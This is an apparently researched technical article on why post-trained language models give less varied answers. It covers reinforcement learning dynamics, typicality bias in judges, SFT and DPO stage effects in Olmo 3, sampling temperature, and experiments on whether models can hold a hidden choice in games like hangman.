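Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed training that maximises average reward in small steps. In their simplified model, each answer $i$ has its own adjustable score, which determines its probability $p_i$. The ratio between two answers then changes at the rate

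$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where the advantage $a_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ minus the current average reward. Each advantage is multiplied by the answer's own probability, because the model practises common answers more often. A common answer therefore gains on a rare one with the same reward.

A model might give one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers the other 20%. Its average reward is then 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The more common one gets a push of $0.6\times0.2=0.12$ and the other a push of 0.04. If we follow the equation until 99% of responses are correct, the ratio between the two answers rises from 3:1 to about 10:1.

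Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, even when the good answers earn equal rewards, but in their equation it happens only if some other answers earn less. If every answer earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the ratios between the answers' probabilities don't change. The ratios also drift more slowly as errors become rare. A KL penalty pushes them back towards the reference model's ratios, although a weak penalty may have little effect before training ends.

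Their proposed correction divides an answer's reward by how often the model gives it. They tested it on grids with several equally rewarded peaks, using a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each attempt with others in the same group. In two dimensions, the standard version settled on one peak, while the corrected version covered them all. In four dimensions, the corrected version was only moderately closer to the target distribution than the standard version was.

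Sampling adds another bias, because training can reinforce only the responses that are sampled. If a developer draws eight responses to a problem, a correct method with a probability of 30% has a 94% chance of appearing at least once, while one with a probability of 2% has only a 15% chance. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this selection bias. They prove that when two responses are both correct, the one that starts out more likely has at least as good a chance of gaining probability as the other. In their model, a correct response that is never sampled gets the same reward as a wrong one.

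They also describe a reinforcement bias, in which a correct response gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. This alone does not narrow the choice among correct answers. If 30% becomes 60% and 2% becomes 4%, the common method gains far more, but the ratio is still 15 to 1. In their account, the ratio changes because of the missed samples.

When answers earn equal rewards, training has no built-in tendency to restore a rare one, and small chance changes can accumulate. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) studied long RLVR runs on maths problems. Accuracy eventually fell abruptly with all five ordinary training recipes they tried, including two with a divergence penalty. They attribute the failure to a gradual concentration on one strategy, meaning a group of responses that training strengthens or weakens together. They also prove that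 no fixed penalty can always prevent this concentration, because a large enough difference in effective reward will outweigh the penalty.

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that the formula for $\pi^*$ does not apply to RLVR runs without a KL penalty, although learning from the model's own samples still tends to keep it near its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that even when developers include a penalty, it often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. The released model may therefore be some distance from any optimum, and when training stopped can matter as much as the value of $\beta$.

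### Typical answers

Judges may prefer an answer partly because it is familiar. *Verbalized Sampling*, which also proposes a prompting method for recovering variety, calls this typicality bias and links it to psychological findings that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. It models the reward as

$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\lambda\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+\text{noise}$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the response and $\lambda$ measures how strongly judges favour text that a base model would be likely to write. To estimate $\lambda$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Those with a higher probability per token tended to receive higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate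 of $\lambda$ was 0.57 with one large base model supplying the probabilities and 0.65 with another.

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad\gamma=1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

If several answers are equally useful, their final probabilities are proportional to their starting probabilities raised to the power $\gamma$. With $\lambda=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7. In the earlier example, the four named foods started at 30% for pizza, 25% for sushi, 20% for haggis and 15% for apples. Among those four alone, pizza ends at about 73%, sushi at 22%, haggis at 5% and apples below 1%. Without typicality bias, equally useful foods would have kept their starting ratios.

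These percentages are only illustrative, because the study measured probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole response, and helpfulness ratings may not be on the same scale as Bradley–Terry rewards. Part of the measured $\lambda$ may also reflect real quality. Clear, well-organised writing may be both more probable under a base model and more helpful, and matching responses on correctness does not remove differences in clarity.

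Some of the effect may still come from judges actually preferring familiar answers, and if so, better reward models won't remove that part. Skobelev and colleagues note that a reward model that estimates judges' preferences perfectly will reproduce their bias towards conventional responses, however much preference data it learns from.

### Judges who want different things

People often disagree about which response is better. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which pairs of judges agreed on 68% of comparisons in one and 72% in the other. If every comparison divided the judges in the same proportions, 68% agreement would mean an 80/20 split, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. But judges are probably close to unanimous on some comparisons and almost evenly split on others.

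Whether amplifying the majority does harm depends on why the judges disagree. If a question has one right answer and some judges make mistakes, a model that follows the majority will usually be more accurate than one that repeats the mistakes as often as the judges make them. Slocum and colleagues report a disagreement rate of 37% in one of their datasets and note that researchers attribute much of it to random noise. They suggest this is one reason their method worked best when it kept some amplification.

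Judges may also disagree because they want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this as a problem of hidden context, which is information that affects a judgement but is missing from the data. If half the judges strongly prefer curt replies and half strongly prefer chatty ones, the data show an even split. Judges who did not care about tone would produce the same split. In both cases, the reward model would give the two kinds of reply the same score.

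With more than two possible answers, the majority's favourite can even lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues connect reward learning with the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each candidate by how well it does against all the others. Suppose 60% of judges rank a curt reply first, a moderate one second and a chatty one third. The other 40% rank the moderate reply first, the chatty one second and the curt one third. If judges compare each pair equally often, the results are:

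| Reply | Wins against curt | Wins against moderate | Wins against chatty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Moderate | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Chatty | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives the moderate reply the highest reward, about 0.31 above the curt one, although 60% of judges prefer the curt reply to either alternative. If a model wrote each reply equally often before training, then after training with $\beta=0.1$ it would write the moderate reply about 95% of the time. It would commit across responses to the middle tone, which most judges ranked second.

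The result also depends on which replies the judges compare. If developers had left out the chatty reply, the curt one would have won 60% of the remaining comparisons, and the same training would have given it a probability of 98.3%.

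## The training stages at which answers narrow

Preference training can in theory concentrate a model's answers, but the first well-known case of mode collapse in a language model turned out not to come from RLHF. The pseudonymous researcher janus described it in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. Davinci's replies varied much more. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97.

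Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the replies, and at 1.9 they broke down into nonsense before they moved away from the stock answer. When janus rewrote parts of a reply and let the model continue, the continuation fitted the new text at first but usually ended with almost the same sentence as before, leaving each person to decide whether bugs are real.

In the post's original title, janus blamed RLHF. In November 2022, janus added a correction after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Other researchers at Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus had done this work, replied in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on samples that people had rated highly.

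In the reply's test of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, the preference for 97 did not appear. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones. The reply argues that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model's entropy close to where it started, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

The penalty is a weaker safeguard than that suggests. In the earlier example, where 60% of judges preferred one answer, that answer still rose from 50% to 98.3% with a penalty of $\beta=0.1$. The researchers noted that their bound on the change in entropy might be too loose to matter. They also acknowledged that the GPT-4 report, published after they wrote the reply, describes a case in which RLHF lowered entropy.

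Commenters on the reply objected that davinci was the wrong comparison, because text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were built on another base model, code-davinci-002. The researchers added that model, and their main observations changed little. Another commenter found text-davinci-003 the least varied of the models at writing poems, and suggested that per-token entropy does not capture this kind of repetition. For example, janus's post describes a model that OpenAI had trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, whose stories all ended up at a wedding party. Such stories can differ in nearly every sentence, so the next token may stay uncertain even when the ending is predictable.

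*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes diversity in next-token predictions from diversity in finished outputs, and finds that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. Measuring next-token entropy on four prompts therefore could not establish which stage narrows a model's responses.

### Comparing whole responses

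In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early controlled comparison of finished outputs. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight base model on about 120,000 Reddit posts paired with summaries, then applied RLHF with $\beta=0.05$. They also tested a pair of instruction-following models trained by other researchers. For each of 500 prompts, they drew 16 outputs at temperature 1, compared the outputs' wording and meaning, and measured how often they contradicted each other.

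After RLHF, the outputs for a given prompt were substantially less diverse than after SFT alone. Outputs for different prompts also became more alike on some measures. But the RLHF models performed better than the SFT models, especially on prompts unlike the training data.

The comparison starts from the SFT model, so it cannot show how much variety SFT had already removed. In addition, the SFT examples for the instruction-following models came from text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. The "SFT only" model learned to imitate that model and may have picked up some of its narrowness.

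*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the separate effects of SFT and DPO on the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, when two sizes of the open model OLMo-2 wrote stories. In the 7-billion-weight model, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-weight model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6% against 14.9% for SFT. In a separate comparison of preference-training methods, the branching factor was 2.35 after SFT and fell to 2.17 with DPO and 2.19 with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. It fell less with iterative DPO, which repeats DPO over several rounds.

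### Olmo 3 from base model to assistant

The most detailed stage-by-stage evidence comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. The study covers 13 versions with 7 billion weights:

- the base model
- three stages of Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers
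- three stages of Instruct, which answers directly
- six RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks included summaries, maths, code, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses, removed any written reasoning and turned each answer into an embedding $e_i$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Semantic diversity is the average distance between pairs of answers:

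$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j),\qquad K=16$$

It is 0 when all the embeddings are the same and rises as the answers differ more in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Model line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
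| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss of diversity came before preference training began. The Instruct figures need more care because Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. The Think model had only 38% of the base model's diversity at that point, and Instruct's SFT raised this to 62%. Both SFT stages trained on the same prediction loss, but diversity fell in the first and rose in the second.

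Karouzos and colleagues suggest the training data as the explanation. The roughly 2.3 million Think examples came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct examples came from more sources, including several GPT models. But the Instruct data also left out the written reasoning and added examples of calling software functions, and retraining a narrowed model may make its answers more varied whatever data is used. The number of sources is a plausible explanation, but the study did not test it separately.

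DPO removed little diversity in the Think line, partly because little remained by then. It removed 4 of the remaining 38 points, or about 11%, compared with 23 of 62, or 37%, in the Instruct line. How the loss was split between SFT and DPO also varied by task. On news summaries from one dataset, Instruct lost 20% of the base model's diversity at SFT and 53% at DPO, while on questions about contested values it lost 65% at SFT and 11% at DPO.

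The 93% for RL-Zero does not show that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these models had changed little from the base model in other ways too. On school maths problems they scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One version that trained for longer on code improved from 2% to 67% on a set of programming problems. Its programs were as varied overall as the base model's, but the correct ones were more alike. In the Instruct line, the reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school maths.

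#### Temperature and wording

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6, which exaggerates any preference a model has. Suppose a base model splits 60/40 between answers A and B, and an assistant splits 90/10. At temperature 1, two responses differ 48% of the time for the base model and 18% for the assistant. At 0.6, the splits become about 66/34 and 97.5/2.5, and two responses differ 45% and 5% of the time. They also dropped the least likely tokens once the others made up 95% of the probability. If a single token decided the answer, that would remove B from the assistant's responses.

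The measured losses may therefore be larger than they would be at temperature 1. Karouzos and colleagues also tested the base model at its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1, and its average diversity rose from 0.323 to 0.368. That increase is small compared with the losses in the table, but they did not run this test on the assistants, whose answers could change more.

Variety of wording and variety of meaning often moved in opposite directions. On story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The commenters on the 2023 reply had suspected this pattern. In paired comparisons, a judge model chose Think's stories over the base model's 97% of the time.

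Writing out its reasoning first might itself steer Think towards one answer, so Karouzos and colleagues also had it answer without that step. They concluded that this never restores diversity, and on most tasks it made little difference. But their own results for summaries contradict that conclusion. Diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, and from 0.091 to 0.220 and 0.092 to 0.167 on two sets of news articles. The summaries also became much worse, so at least part of the added diversity may have come from bad ones.

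### Fewer mistakes or fewer right answers

A model that stops making mistakes usually gives less varied answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 responses and once over only the correct ones, to separate this effect from a narrowing among good answers.

On the school maths problems, diversity across all responses fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the final Instruct model. Among correct responses, it fell from 0.135 to 0.074. The drop among correct responses (0.061) is about 65% of the drop across all responses (0.094). The last column below gives the same calculation for each task.

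| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| Format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Code (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
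| Code (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

Almost all the variety lost on HumanEval was among wrong programs. Wrong responses accounted for almost none of the loss on the format instructions, where a response can satisfy the rules in many ways. For MBPP, the paper reports 62% in its table but 38% in its text, apparently because the figure in the text is the share due to mistakes.

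The split is approximate. The correct-only measure requires at least two correct responses to a problem, and the base model solves fewer problems than Instruct, so the two averages may cover different problems. The base model's correct responses probably come mostly from easier problems.

The narrowing among right answers reduces the benefit of drawing many responses and taking the most frequent answer, a common way to improve accuracy. This method works only if the responses don't all make the same mistake. With 16 responses, it raised the base model's score on school maths from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think is still the better model, and it had much less room to improve. On algebra, though, an RL-Zero model gained 15 points, while Think without its written reasoning gained only 7, even though both started at about 49% accuracy. Think's correct answers in this mode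 were half as diverse as the RL-Zero model's.

### How supervised fine-tuning narrows answers

SFT uses the prediction loss, and the ideal predictor reproduces the spread of answers in its data. If the examples come from several sources, and source $s$ supplies a share $w_s$ of them, the best possible model for a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_s w_s\,p_s(y\mid x)$$

where $p_s(y\mid x)$ is how often that source gives answer $y$. Suppose half the examples come from an assistant that names pizza 90% of the time and half from one that names it 70% of the time. The ideal student names pizza 80% of the time, even if it started at 30%. It has matched its data perfectly, but the data cover fewer answers than people's writing does.

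The stage at which a model narrows can therefore differ from the stage that caused the narrowing. If preference training led the two assistants to favor pizza, SFT on their answers passes that tendency on to a student model that never had any preference training.

Selecting examples by quality has a similar effect. Suppose a model names pizza and sushi equally often, and a developer draws 16 responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If pizza always scores a little higher, the developer keeps a sushi response only when all 16 name sushi, which happens about once in 65,000 prompts. SFT on the selected responses would make the model name pizza almost every time. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, without reinforcement learning, and that selection could have narrowed the model's answers in this way. This is a guess, because the details of the selection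 are not public.

A varied dataset can teach a model to vary its answers even when each prompt has only one reply, as it does in pretraining, because the model processes similar prompts with the same weights. If a thousand requests for a recommendation each have a different reply, the model cannot easily fit them all by favouring one kind of reply. But if the replies share a structure or point of view, training on them does not discourage the model from committing to it.

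Training on data from people can instead make answers more varied. In the experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, a few thousand individual survey answers brought models close to the human level of variety. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), however, fine-tuning on human-written maths teaching items and essay feedback in most cases did little to increase the variety of teaching approaches. SFT on essay feedback was the exception, but 41.5% of that model's comments contained questions, compared with 27% of the human comments it had learned from, and its vocabulary became less varied. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, was 20 times higher for essay feedback than for maths, so the weak results on maths may partly reflect how little the training changed the model.

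### One-sided training and the ability to switch

A model that usually gives one answer may still be able to give another when a user asks for it. For example, an assistant can suggest a recipe with meat by default and switch once it learns the user is vegan. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether training towards one perspective damages this ability. It distinguishes default collapse, in which responses to a neutral prompt concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, in which a model stops following explicit instructions to take another.

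One study used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, it trained one copy of a model towards each value. It applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO to GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF to Llama-3.1. The test questions also covered work and family, which the training questions left out.

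All three methods produced both effects. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The shift extended to work and family, and to answers the models wrote in their own words.

The models were initially good at following instructions to take the other side, but they also became worse at this as training continued. With DPO and RLHF, this ability declined more when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. It lasted longer in written answers than in multiple-choice ones. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it, but they became worse at this too with more training.

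Dierking and colleagues then asked the models which option matched a given value, without asking them to adopt it. Where steering failed, the models had usually also lost the ability to identify the matching option, so most failures were not cases of a model recognising the option and refusing to choose it. Extra training on recognition questions alone made the models much more steerable again and left their default answers mostly unchanged. A model can therefore commit to one side when prompted neutrally and still adopt the other on request.

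Every training example in these runs favoured the same side, except in some RLHF runs with deliberately reversed labels. Dierking and colleagues did this to isolate the effect. They do not present the experiment as a model of how companies train assistants, since that training usually combines many aims. The experiment does show that neither kind of loss requires preference training, because SFT on one-sided answers caused both.

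### Different models with the same answer

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined variety across models and, according to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, found that assistants from a wide range of model families and sizes give very similar outputs. If each assistant settled on a different food instead, a person who consulted several would still get varied suggestions.

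If separate models start with similar preferences, narrowing can make them more alike even when neither developer has copied the other. If two base models both divide their answers among pizza, sushi, haggis and apples in the proportions 30, 25, 20 and 15, their answers will match about 27% of the time. If post-training then favours typical answers as strongly as in the earlier example, both models will answer pizza about 73% of the time, sushi 22%, haggis 5% and apples under 1%, and their answers will match about 58% of the time.

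Shared training data can further increase the similarity between assistants. Two assistants whose SFT examples come from the same teacher models will tend to favour the same answers, even if they started from different base models. But if small random differences in training determine which answer each model favours, two models can each become very repetitive and still disagree with each other. Repeated sampling from one assistant cannot distinguish these cases, so a test of similarity has to give the same prompts to several models and compare their answers.

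## When a single response becomes fixed on one answer

In the earlier spelling example, sampling the word "colour" nearly settled whether the author was British. Most words are weaker evidence, so a response may take several of them to become fixed on one answer.

### How sampled words settle a response

Suppose the text so far fits two plans equally well: an answer about pizza (A) and an answer about sushi (B). The program then draws a word $w$ that has a probability of 18% in answers about pizza and 2% in answers about sushi. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are

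$$\frac{P(A\mid w)}{P(B\mid w)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(w\mid A)}{P(w\mid B)}$$

The word is nine times as likely under the pizza plan, so the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1 and pizza's probability rises to 90%. A second such word makes the odds 81:1, or 98.8%, and a third makes them 729:1. A word that is only 1.1 times as likely under one plan raises that plan's probability from 50% to 52.4%, and it would take 49 such words to pass 99%. The subject of a reply can therefore become nearly certain within a few words, while a subtler feature, such as its tone, stays uncertain for a paragraph.

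These draws don't favour either food on average. Suppose the next word must be "oven" or "rice", and "oven" has a 90% chance under the pizza plan and a 10% chance under the sushi plan. Half the runs draw "oven" and move to 90% pizza, and the other half draw "rice" and move to 10%. Each run has nearly settled on one food, but the average probability of pizza across runs is still 50%.

As with the hidden explanations discussed earlier, the network need not represent either plan. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the possible continuations as a tree that branches at every token. Sampling follows one path through the tree.

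### Temperature, greedy decoding and nucleus sampling

The average stays at 50% only if the program samples at temperature 1. At temperature $T$, it draws token $i$ with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 turns a 60/40 split into 69/31, because it squares the probabilities ($0.6^2=0.36$ and $0.4^2=0.16$) and rescales them to sum to one. At 0.1, the split becomes 98.3/1.7. Greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, is the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

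The effect compounds over a response. After "oven" has moved a reply to 90% pizza, a second word of the same kind has an 18% chance of favoring sushi at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, that chance is under 5%, so the second word is much less likely to undo the effect of the first.

Temperature also acts on individual tokens rather than whole answers, so it can change which answer is most common. For example, 60% of a model's replies might be about pizza, with three different opening words at 20% each, while the other 40% are about sushi and all open with the same word. Greedy decoding picks the sushi opening every time. At a temperature of 0.5, pizza's share falls from 60% to 43%, because squaring the probabilities gives pizza $3\times0.2^2=0.12$ and sushi $0.4^2=0.16$.

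Nucleus sampling, which the Olmo 3 study also used, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen total, and drops the rest. If pizza has a probability of 30%, sushi 25%, haggis 20% and apples 15%, a total of 70% keeps only the first three foods. Pizza's probability then rises to 40%, and apples never appear.

A sharper rule also changes the text the model uses to make later predictions. G. and Lindsey had a base model, Llama-3.1-70B, continue 20 passages of web text at each of several temperatures. At temperature 1, its next-token entropy stayed roughly flat as the text went on. Entropy fell at lower temperatures and rose at a high one. They attribute the fall to the model becoming more confident about the next token after a run of unsurprising ones.

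### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how late a chatbot can settle on an answer. A user tells the chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object first, but the chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones, and it need not have chosen an object until it names one.

Suppose 16 objects are equally likely at the start and eight of them are alive. When asked whether the object is alive, the model answers yes half the time, and either answer leaves eight candidates. After four questions that each halve the set, the sampled answers have selected one object.

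If the model gave every answer with exactly the right probability, its finished games would look the same as those of a person who had picked an object at random beforehand. Each object would be the secret in one game out of 16, and no game would contain a contradiction. Readers therefore cannot tell from a transcript when the player chose the object.

A user can test whether the chatbot fixed its object at the start by regenerating the response that reveals it. Shanahan and colleagues say the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, which could not happen if it had fixed the object at the start. They don't report how often this happens. Getting the same object again would be weak evidence that the chatbot had fixed it, because greedy decoding or a strong preference for one object would also produce the same name twice.

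### Can a model keep a secret?

More recent work has turned this thought experiment into tests. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) begins with a proof. Suppose a model hosts a game of hangman, the visible letters are "_ _ z z", and the player guesses J. The host must say yes if the secret word is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". A model whose only input is the public conversation has the same probability of saying yes in both cases, so an earlier private choice cannot affect its reply. Reasoning models may write down a word in their hidden reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn.

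As in the earlier example of the secret number, the argument rules out only a choice that varies between runs. A host that uses "jazz" in every game would need no memory and could pass, though the theorem makes no exception for it.

Baldelli and colleagues had four open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families host hangman or play a patient with a hidden illness, in 50 conversations per model and task. After four turns, they split each conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model for its secret. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate, and one of the five candidates was the answer the model gave in the first branch. A model passed if it had not given the secret away earlier and said yes only to that answer. The table shows the range of pass rates across the four models.

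| What the model could see | Hangman | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Also all its earlier hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Also short private notes, rewritten each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

A model with no stored secret can pass by luck. If it treated five candidates as equally likely and answered each branch independently on that basis, it would say yes to the revealed one 20% of the time and no to all four others 41% of the time, so it would pass about 8% of games. Most of the scores in the first row are near 8%. Four commercial-style memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the conversation, scored between 0% and 14% at hangman because the secret had never been in the conversation. Private memory did not always help. Qwen3-32B never scored above 20% as the patient, a role in which it often gave its condition away.

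Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, repeating each question 200 times. If a model has picked one number and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying yes must add up to 1 across the ten numbers. For 11 of the models the sum was 0.05 or less, because they said no to nearly everything. When models did say yes, it was mostly to 7.

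A sum of 1 would not have proved that the model had picked a number, because a model that hadn't picked one could still answer yes to each number at rates that add up to 1. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 for the range 1 to 10, with 0.605 of that coming from the number 7. But its sum was 2.18 for 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20, so the result close to 1 looks like a coincidence.

The same researchers also played a longer guessing game with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, asking up to 250 questions such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of its games without contradicting itself. When the researchers told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings of size and weight, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, so many of the contradictions must come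 from bad comparisons. The lack of a secret object, which Huang and colleagues blame for the contradictions, is at most part of the cause.

None of this applies when the prompt supplies the secret. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), a model receives a word such as "umbrella" and writes a story without stating it. A guesser then tries to identify the word from the story. The word is part of the text the model continues, so every later state can depend on it.

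### Topics that are settled before the first word

In hangman, the user expects the secret to vary. With the food prompt, an assistant's default may be so strong that the topic is settled as soon as it has processed the request. G. and Lindsey tested eight open prompts, which asked for a food, a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. They drew 50 completions of each at temperature 1 from a base model and from its instruction-tuned version, then recorded the topics. For every prompt, the instruction-tuned model produced fewer topics than the base model, and its most common topic took up a larger share of completions.

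All 50 runs start from the same state, so the greater agreement among the instruction-tuned model's runs means that more of its answer is fixed before the first word, whereas the base model's answer depends more on which words are sampled.

#### Confidence on the model's own text

Once a reply is under way, the assistant's own words seem to make it even more certain of the next token. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median next-token entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text. The two kinds of text differ in many ways, so G. and Lindsey also had five assistants answer the same 20 questions and measured each assistant's entropy on all five sets of answers. Every assistant had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama showed no such gap.

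The gap was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with around 70 billion. In the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, it first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, so training on other people's examples is enough to produce it. At that stage it appeared only in text marked as the assistant's turn. After DPO it also appeared in text marked as the user's and in unmarked text, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards widened it further.

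To see how one word changes what follows, they took a fixed context, appended a single token and measured the entropy of the next prediction. If $H$ is the entropy before the token, $\Delta H$ the change and $S$ the token's surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), the results roughly followed

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

$H$ is also the average surprise, so the first term on the right is zero when a token is as surprising as expected. More surprising tokens raised entropy about as much in the base model as in the assistant. The constant $\beta$ was near zero on web text for both models but strongly negative in chat, where even a token of average surprise lowered the assistant's entropy. However, the chat contexts all ended where a reply begins. The first word of any reply may resolve a lot of uncertainty, so some of the drop may be due to that position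 rather than to chat itself.

#### An opening on another topic

If an assistant has already settled on pizza, starting its reply with haggis should raise the entropy of the tokens that follow. G. and Lindsey started the reply with "Haggis is", once after the open food prompt and once after "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They drew ten continuations per condition in each of the eight domains and averaged the entropy over tokens 6 to 300.

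The paper's figure caption states that entropy was higher after the open prompt in every domain, and the abstract and discussion are consistent with this. One sentence in the body states the reverse, which looks like a mistake. In the base model, entropy was lower after the open prompt.

The rise in the assistant's entropy fits a clash with a settled topic, but the wording could also explain it. "Haggis is" sounds like the start of a description of haggis, whereas a reply to a request to think of a food would usually announce the choice first. An opening such as "A food I find interesting is haggis" would have separated the two explanations. The base model's result is also hard to interpret. The paper suggests that the opening narrows an otherwise unconstrained reply, but the same opening appears in both conditions.

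#### Changing the stored prompt

A language model processing a prompt stores two lists of numbers for every token at every layer, called keys and values, in a cache. Later positions get their information about the prompt from this cache. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer a question and then judge whether someone else had written the start of its answer. They overwrote the cached keys and values for the user's question.

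In one version, the model answered the open food prompt freely and correctly reported that nobody had written its opening. When the experimenters replaced the cached question with the one for "Describe haggis", the model reported a planted opening. This happened in all eight domains, though in some it depended on the point at which they made the swap. In the other version, the experimenters planted an opening about haggis, and the model detected it. When they replaced the cached question with the one that matched the planted opening, the model missed the planted text. They ran this version in the five domains where short openings reliably triggered detection. Before the swap, the probability of reporting a planted opening was between 0.56 and 0.99. After it, the probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

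The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer and was about to judge it. The judgement therefore depends on comparing the answer, at that moment, with the cached information about the question.

This result is causal, but it doesn't establish that the original cache stored a choice of food. The replacement cache comes from a prompt that contains the word "haggis", so it would clash with an answer about pizza even if the original cache held nothing about pizza. The original cache may hold a choice of topic, or only the information that the question was open. The model detected the planted haggis opening, which is some evidence for a stored topic, but the opening's odd wording could also explain the detection.

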